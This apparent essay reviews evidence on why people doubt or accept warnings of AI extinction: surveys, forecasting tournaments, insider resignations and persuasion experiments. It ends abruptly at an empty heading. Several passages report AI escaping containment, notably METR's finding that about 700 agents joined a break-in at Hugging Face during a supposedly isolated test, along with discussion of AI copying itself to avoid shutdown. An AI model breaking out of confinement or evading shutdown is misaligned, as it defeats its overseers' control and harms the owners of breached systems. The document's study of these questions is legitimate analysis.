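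The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. But experts who were already worried may have sought out the literature, or joining a community may have given people both the vocabulary and the worry. People who know the terms of astrology probably believe in it more than those who don't, but that doesn't show that the doubters doubt it because they know too little. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, which they are unlikely to have joined if they thought the subject was pointless.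 The link is also fairly weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also ran a small experiment on cause and effect. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the warnings had no clear effect. This was a weak test of the unfamiliarity explanation, because a few minutes of reading won't make anyone familiar with a subject, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. A proper test would offer a course on AI safety to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves months later. Unfamiliarity can't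 explain every sceptic, since those in the Forecasting Research Institute's project hardly changed their estimates after long study.

About 90% of the 1,090 people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and that figure would probably be higher after the progress of the past two years.

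### What the two sides argue about

If doubters and worriers simply wanted different things, we might expect their arguments to come down to values. For *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular in the technology industry. They had AI models break each guest's reasoning into premises and compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, 9,182 pairs in all. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs.

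The researchers then traced each contradiction to its roots, the disagreements that would remain if the others were resolved. About 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually, and that good AI systems will keep bad ones in check as spam filters do with junk email. Yampolskiy replies that there would be no second chance after an extinction.

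Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests hold their views, and their findings are compatible with motivated reasoning. If Kunda is right that people need respectable reasons for what they want to believe, an engineer who wants to keep her job will say on a podcast that progress is gradual, without mentioning her job. But the results suggest that evidence might help where people disagree about forecasts, because forecasts, unlike values, can turn out wrong. The researchers worry that these disagreements will become conflicts of identity if AI becomes a party-political issue.

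### Insiders who raise the alarm

Some people who profit from AI publicly warn that it is dangerous, contrary to what a simple theory of self-interest predicts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Among those who went further in personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down.

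The statement is only weak evidence against the simple theory. It mentions loss of control, not extinction, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the required tools, for use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing probably carried little risk for them, since their own bosses had signed too. A company also loses much less by slowing down together with its rivals than by slowing down alone. And we can't tell from the list what the many employees who didn't sign believe.

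Jacob Coxon's resignation is better evidence because it cost him money. Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he left in September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he quit after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning hardly seems designed to protect their value.

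Evan Hubinger kept his job as head of alignment science at Anthropic and publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Several senior people had already left other companies over safety, including Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023) and Jan Leike (OpenAI, 2024).

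These cases show that people with a stake in AI can acknowledge the danger, but having a stake may still make people more likely to dismiss it. Safety researchers are a special case because their jobs depend on the danger being worth studying. Coxon is a more informative example because he worked on training models, not on safety.

Self-interest may also affect what researchers believe about their competitors. Coxon said that researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can justify staying in her job without lowering her estimate if she believes that someone worse would replace her. That belief may be correct, but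 because it is so convenient for her, a psychologist looking for motivated reasoning at AI companies might do better to study it than estimates of the risk.

### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

Some critics think self-interest gives AI companies a reason to emphasise the risk rather than dismiss it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the media scholar Michael Serazio argues that companies worth so much money need to be selling something immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He accepts that the risks may also be real, and thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

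The science writer Philip Ball is more hostile, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that calling those inventions dangerous flatters the inventors. He complains that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities just because they worked on the technology. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says that such warnings distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

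The sales theory could explain why companies repeat the warnings, but not where the warnings came from. Ball notes that Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in 2014, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both writing about it years before companies were selling chatbots. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the risk, or why Coxon gave up his shares.

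It isn't clear that the warnings help the companies. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Companies don't usually advertise a product by saying they have no plan for making it safe. The September warnings also led a British MP to propose a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. In *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson agrees that fear sells AI. But she wrote in April that the industry's leaders had largely moved on from extinction to predicting job losses, which they had little reason to do if extinction was such a good pitch.

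Tobacco companies responded to evidence of danger by spreading doubt about it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do the opposite and protect themselves by talking constantly about future risks. That may be right, but if self-interest can explain both denial and alarm, we can't tell from someone's interests which to expect. Researchers could test whether extinction warnings help sell AI by showing business customers a description of an AI product with or without such a warning and asking how much they would pay for it.

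AI engineers have a motive to doubt that AI is deadly, but people outside the industry may have reasons to welcome the warnings. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, whereas Leike's very similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because by September 2026 many Americans were angry about data centres. In one survey, 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who already wants to stop a data centre near their home has a motive to believe that AI is deadly.

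### Expecting the end of the world

Religious belief could affect people's reactions in yet another way, because many religions teach how the world will end. Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire on the subject for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026). After six pilot studies, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The questionnaire measures five beliefs:

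- how soon the end will come;
- how far humans will cause it;
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much personal influence one has over it;
- whether it will be good or bad.

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people mean the collapse of civilisation, or a transformation that leads to utopia, rather than extinction.

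Each participant then judged one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against them. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action.

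A person who believes that God will decide when the world ends may agree that a danger is serious and still see little point in fighting it. Of the possible responses to AI, this is closest to accepting the risk without acting on it. But religion can push people in different directions. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored high both on expecting the end soon, which was associated with more support for action, and on expecting God to cause it, which was associated with less. People who thought the end would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action, a result the researchers couldn't explain. The evidence linking beliefs about the end times to climate attitudes is also mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*.

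StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were. The links remained after Billet and colleagues allowed for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and belief in conspiracies. The survey can't establish cause, though. Anxiety might lead a person both to expect the end and to fear every global risk, although the researchers allowed for neuroticism, a tendency to worry.

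The results are limited evidence about AI specifically. Billet names AI among the risks that people see as more severe if they expect the world to end in their lifetime, but only about 280 participants would have judged technological risks, and that category combined AI with disinformation. The "extreme actions" were spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government, so a believer who rejects all three could still support safety tests for AI.

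Expecting the world to end soon seems more likely to make people accept a warning about AI than dismiss it. Some of the voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely may have already expected the world to end in their lifetime, regardless of AI. A pollster could find out how many by adding one question.

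## Does a psychological explanation show that the doubters are wrong?

An engineer may doubt that AI is deadly because she wants to keep her job, and still be right. Philosophers call judging a belief true or false by its origin the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure.

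The origin of a belief can still affect how much we should trust it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that her belief comes entirely from the pill should stop relying on it, because she would believe the same thing even if Napoleon had won. This debunking argument removes her reason for the belief, but it doesn't show that Napoleon won, and she can justify the belief again by checking a history book.

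A psychological explanation of somebody's doubt about AI risk could show, at most, that the doubt is no evidence that AI is safe. It couldn't show that AI is dangerous, and it has no force against a doubter who has good arguments as well as a motive.

### How much is other people's doubt worth?

Suppose 80% of people would dismiss the risk if it were real, and 80% would dismiss it if it weren't. A survey showing that most people dismiss it would then tell us nothing. If instead 80% would dismiss an unreal risk and only 40% a real one, each dismissal would be evidence of 2 to 1 against the risk:

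new odds that the risk is real = old odds × (share who would dismiss a real risk / share who would dismiss an unreal one)

Someone who gives the danger a 20% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 4) and then meets one randomly chosen person who dismisses it should lower the odds to 1/4 × 40/80, or 1 to 8, which is a chance of about 11%.

A bias rarely accounts for everyone's opinion. Suppose fear makes half of all people dismiss the risk whatever the facts. The other half look at the evidence, and dismiss an unreal risk 80% of the time and a real one 20% of the time. Altogether, 90% of people would dismiss an unreal risk and 60% a real one, so a dismissal would be 1.5 times as likely if the risk were unreal. Without the fearful half, it would be four times as likely. In this example, fear makes people's doubt much weaker evidence against the risk, but it is still some evidence.

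To debunk the public's doubt completely, a psychologist would have to find a cause that explains nearly all of it, and none of the proposed causes comes close. If thoughts of death raised the share of people who dismiss the warning from 50% to 53%, which is about what the large replications would allow, then of every 53 people who dismissed it, 50 would have done so anyway.

Counting doubters can also mislead because people copy each other. If ten people judge independently and each one's doubt is 2 to 1 evidence against the risk, their combined evidence is about 1,000 to 1. If all ten took their opinion from the same friend, they provide no more evidence than the friend alone.

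Igor Ivanov, who lived in Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, told Joep Meindertsma that his friends took the troops on the border for political pressure and that only "the weirdos" expected a war. His friends' doubt was uninformative, because they would probably have been just as calm if the troops had been about to go home. But people remember warnings that came true better than false alarms, so the story is no reason to believe the next warning that most people dismiss.

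### Putting believers to the same test

Sceptics have offered several explanations for alarm about AI. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) blames films about murderous robots, social bubbles in which worried people hear only from each other, and "audience capture", in which writers make more extreme claims because these attract attention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Emily Bender (2026) says that scientists who talk about thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction scenarios about AI "primarily a vessel for fear".

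If films were the only reason people feared AI, they would fear it whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear would not be evidence of danger. But there is little evidence that films cause this fear, and Butterick doesn't reject every part of the scenarios. He finds it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of confinement, and says this is already happening.

Selection into the field is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for extinction risk, and 100 find it convincing if the risk is real but only 50 do if it isn't. Only the convinced students become AI safety researchers. A later survey will find that all of these researchers are worried in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence either way, although the number who joined would be.

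Personality could also affect who goes into AI safety. Ivanov describes himself as an anxious person and thinks this adds to his urge to act. He also says he finds the work "a lot of fun". His anxiety and enjoyment don't depend on whether AI is dangerous, but they don't refute his arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides some data on selection. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In an online discussion of the results, one commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, but nobody tested this.

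Published evidence of biased reasoning among believers comes from the same tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. A sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later would also explain the pattern.

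### What the doubters argue

Psychology makes the number of people on each side less informative, which leaves their arguments. Several sceptics replied in print to Jacob Coxon's warning, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose article Hamiel recommends. Hamiel himself mainly complains that worried people never explain how AI would kill everyone. When he presses them for details, they answer that a superintelligence would "figure it out", which he calls magic. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which couldn't show that AI would definitely threaten extinction in any scenario it examined, but couldn't rule it out. Hamiel thinks worried people treat that uncertainty as a forecast.

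When doubters ask exactly how AI would cause extinction, believers often reply that an amateur playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess champion starts with the same pieces as the amateur, while an AI system would have to get hold of laboratories, weapons or factories. Asking for details can also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed scenario to be more likely than the general claim it falls under. A believer who can't name the exact method may still be right that one exists.

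Hamiel also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. By late 2026 that claim was too strong. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but it has not taken over the whole process. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

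Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats the risk as the chance of a hazard multiplied by the value of what it could destroy and by how vulnerable that is. He argues that if someone uses AI to design a deadly virus, the hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and if it could be made, people would probably make it later without AI. He therefore thinks anyone who takes the danger seriously should support public health at least as strongly as AI regulation, which he also favors.

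Benthall's argument is weak where it assumes that AI only brings the date forward, because AI could also increase the number of people able to do the damage. If each person who can build such a virus has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, the yearly chance of a release is about 0.1% with 100 such people and nearly 10% with 10,000. The argument also applies less well to an AI system that acts for itself. Benthall accepts that this is a separate question, and wants social scientists to study how people could resist such a system, for instance by cutting off its energy and components.

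In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of the change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would sweep aside human and organisational obstacles. They also want a broad set of defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected of them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" covers inventions as important as electricity and the internet.

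If they are right, people would have time to notice a dangerous system and respond. However, organisations' slowness to adopt technology wouldn't delay an AI system that breaks into computers, because it doesn't need their owners to adopt it. METR, the evaluation group, found that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated test. The incident shows that containment can fail, but the agents still ran on computers that people had provided, so it doesn't show that AI could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

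*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the earlier essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Its author admits to sharing that wish. This may explain the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence about whether organisations slow AI down. The author seems to recognise this, and goes on to criticise the essay's arguments.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological case against scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. In the two he examines, each setback makes the next more likely, and hardly anyone fights back. He argues that real people would organise, resist and change course. That would make a smooth loss of control less likely, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because Jedlička also expects the approach of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict.

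### Does the disagreement survive careful debate?

If doubters were only avoiding the subject, months of paid work on it should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October and involved 169 people. They forecast alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and revised their estimates. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on distant questions they rewarded correct predictions of other participants' answers. Few people changed their minds. At the end, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up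 the AI results with the institute.

The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters did better on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The result therefore may not mean that good judges are less worried.

Critics objected that the two sides had barely talked. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Partly in response, the institute ran the follow-up project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried people in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes about 35 moderated video calls, in which one person from each side summarised the other's view and looked for evidence that might change both their minds.

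The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median hardly moved, as described earlier. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself had little effect on either group's estimates, so avoiding the subject can't explain these sceptics' doubt.

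Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates if they happened. The table shows five of them. All figures are group medians, and the researchers calculated the "if not" figures from participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (sceptics / worried) | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe (if it happens / if not) | Worried group's estimate (if it happens / if not) |
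|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
| Major powers go to war | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |

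The first event was one of the best cruxes, because sceptics distrusted theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning whether it happened would narrow the gap, on average, only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

Doubters who expect their estimate of the risk to change little aren't necessarily stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without inconsistency, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Their current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by likelihood, and a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%.

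Both groups would pay close attention if people like themselves changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely see such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

The two sides disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

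*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people must agree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates. The two groups started from very different assumptions. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Karger and colleagues are right that a biased search for evidence could produce a lasting disagreement, but so could these different starting points.

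Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars asked about their experience reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### Whose forecasts have come true?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows are scores on standard tests of AI models, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

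| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because AI improving faster than expected would explain all four. The combined evidence is therefore probably closer to what a single question provides, which is 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

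The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions overall. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen. The same rule would correctly predict no extinction every year until extinction happened.

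Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the track record to decide which side to trust about extinction. It weakens the sceptics' assumption that AI will develop slowly, but they had other reasons for doubt. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and AI experts put it at 2%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 1% and the experts raised theirs to 6%. Even if faster progress convinced everyone that the technology would arrive by then, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

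In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Anyone who still argues that AI can't do original mathematics is wrong. But the participants in the 2023 project had said that AI solving new mathematical problems would barely affect their estimates, and the worried group expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. Proving a theorem is very different from killing everyone on Earth, including people in remote places who would try to defend themselves.

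The sceptics promised to respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than any proof is, although it isn't the same as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have changed their estimates.

### When is it fair to call a view dismissal?

A low probability of extinction isn't enough reason to dismiss the risk. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". The tournament's organisers asked how forecasters would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of preventing global catastrophes, and superforecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely still gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI.

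A fairer test is whether the person can explain the argument they reject in terms its supporters would accept. The participants in the 2023 project could do this. Someone who thinks the argument is about robots becoming angry hasn't considered it yet, though that may be because nobody has explained it to them.

The doubters' reasons should also be about AI. "People have always predicted the end of the world" is a decent reason to start with a low estimate, but a person could say it just as confidently right before a real catastrophe. CSET's policy brief *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends assessing the evidence for a risk separately from the evidence against it. Two people may both put the risk at 1% when one has found good evidence of safety and the other has found no evidence either way. The second person may be dismissing the risk, or may just be unsure how to express ignorance as a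 number.

Another sign is whether anything could change the person's mind. A doubter who names a test in advance and revises their estimate when the result goes against them is reasoning about the evidence. If they invent a harder test every time instead, the charge of dismissal becomes much more plausible. A similar charge is plausible against a believer who treats every year without a disaster as proof that the eventual disaster will be worse.

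Attributing doubts to a particular motive takes further evidence about the person or group who holds them. An accuser would need to show that the doubters' opinions change when their interests do, even though the evidence about AI risk stays the same. Showing that engineers in general have an interest in thinking AI is safe isn't enough.

Even a real case of dismissal may be sensible, because nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim. A nurse who hears about extinction from AI at the end of a night shift and shrugs it off hasn't weighed the argument. She may still be right about the risk, and it is reasonable for her to sleep rather than look into it.

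## Do warnings about AI extinction persuade people or put them off?

Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who campaign on AI risk not to mention extinction. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers people's defences against thoughts of death, and that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

If warnings put people off, those who read one should end up less concerned than similar people who didn't, or at best equally concerned. If people are calm mainly because they have never heard the case, a warning should make them more concerned, especially those who knew least beforehand. People who feel powerless to help could believe the warning and worry more, but still do nothing. Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities and failed. If those priorities are as settled as this suggests, people could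 raise their estimate of the danger and still rank it below other problems. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure belief, worry, support for policies and action separately.

A fall in concern after a warning would be good evidence of a defensive reaction. No change would be ambiguous, because people who reject the warning and people who had already heard its arguments would both give the same answers as before.

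### Headlines about the end of humanity

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

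In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25. On a ten-point version of the question, the difference was 0.31, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. If the standard deviation on the five-point scale was between 1 and 1.2, which is typical of such questions, the effect size *d* was between 0.2 and 0.3. That is a small effect, but defensive denial predicts that the headlines would lower the ratings.

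The extinction headlines may have made people gloomier about AI in general. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds as much as they raised the ratings for catastrophe. In the third, they raised the present-harm ratings by 0.12 points, which was not significant after correction. So perhaps half of the effect or less was specific to extinction.

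An average can also rise while a minority of readers react defensively. If 38% of readers moved up one point and 10% moved down one, the average would rise by 0.28 points. Opposite reactions like these would usually make the answers more spread out than the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could check for this.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. This is probably not the main explanation, because Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found in 2019 that even telling participants in online survey experiments what the researchers expected hardly changed the results. A more serious limitation is that the main question was whether AI would cause these outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi themselves came to think this mixed up different judgments, and it doesn't measure worry.

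The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found a slight difference in the opposite direction. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could be distracted even if individuals aren't, for instance in how they spend research money.

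### A longer read

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes people's opinions, and found little or no effect. To check whether any text could change opinions in one sitting, they had another 100 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and serious harms to society, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

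The researchers analysed only the 97 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. After reading, these people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was very strong (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change over no change). They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of 37). Their views changed little or not at all on whether AI would replace human workers and on how far users and developers are responsible for harm.

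The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the outcome closest to the argument for extinction. One of its statements was that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. The packet clearly made people think worse of AI, but 97 people were too few to show whether it persuaded them of the central claim.

The finding on safety testing is also less secure than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If people tended to answer the later questions more pessimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall regardless of what they read. The other 718 participants answered the same two sets of questions before and after reading more neutral descriptions of AI, so subtracting their change from that of the Doomsday readers would correct for any difference between the questions.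 The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this weakness, because its wording stayed the same.

### Articles and videos from the news

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, has tested how real media items affect people's views of AI risk. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch participants, split into ten surveys of 50, each read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the three most likely causes of extinction before and after. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% added AI to their list or moved it up.

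In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked how worried they were on a scale from 0 to 10. Average worry rose after every item, by between 0.7 points for a Fox News video and 1.5 points for items from CNN and *The Economist*. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

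The largest of these rises followed the bluntest item, a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that building superhuman AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should shut the work down. If stark warnings of death put people off, this article should have done worst. One of the smallest rises followed another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten. But with only 50 people per item, the order could easily change if someone repeated the study.

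The Observatory also found that people tended to respond more to sources they trusted. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* or *The Economist*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI rather than an expert explaining why AI might kill people. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show the same article under different outlets' names.

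Neither study had a control group. Participants were asked what could cause extinction a few minutes after reading that AI could, so their answers partly reflect whether they had been paying attention. They could also have reported more worry and higher estimates the second time because they thought they were expected to. These studies are therefore much weaker evidence of persuasion than Hoes and Gilardi's, although the results point in the same direction.

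### An evening at Harvard

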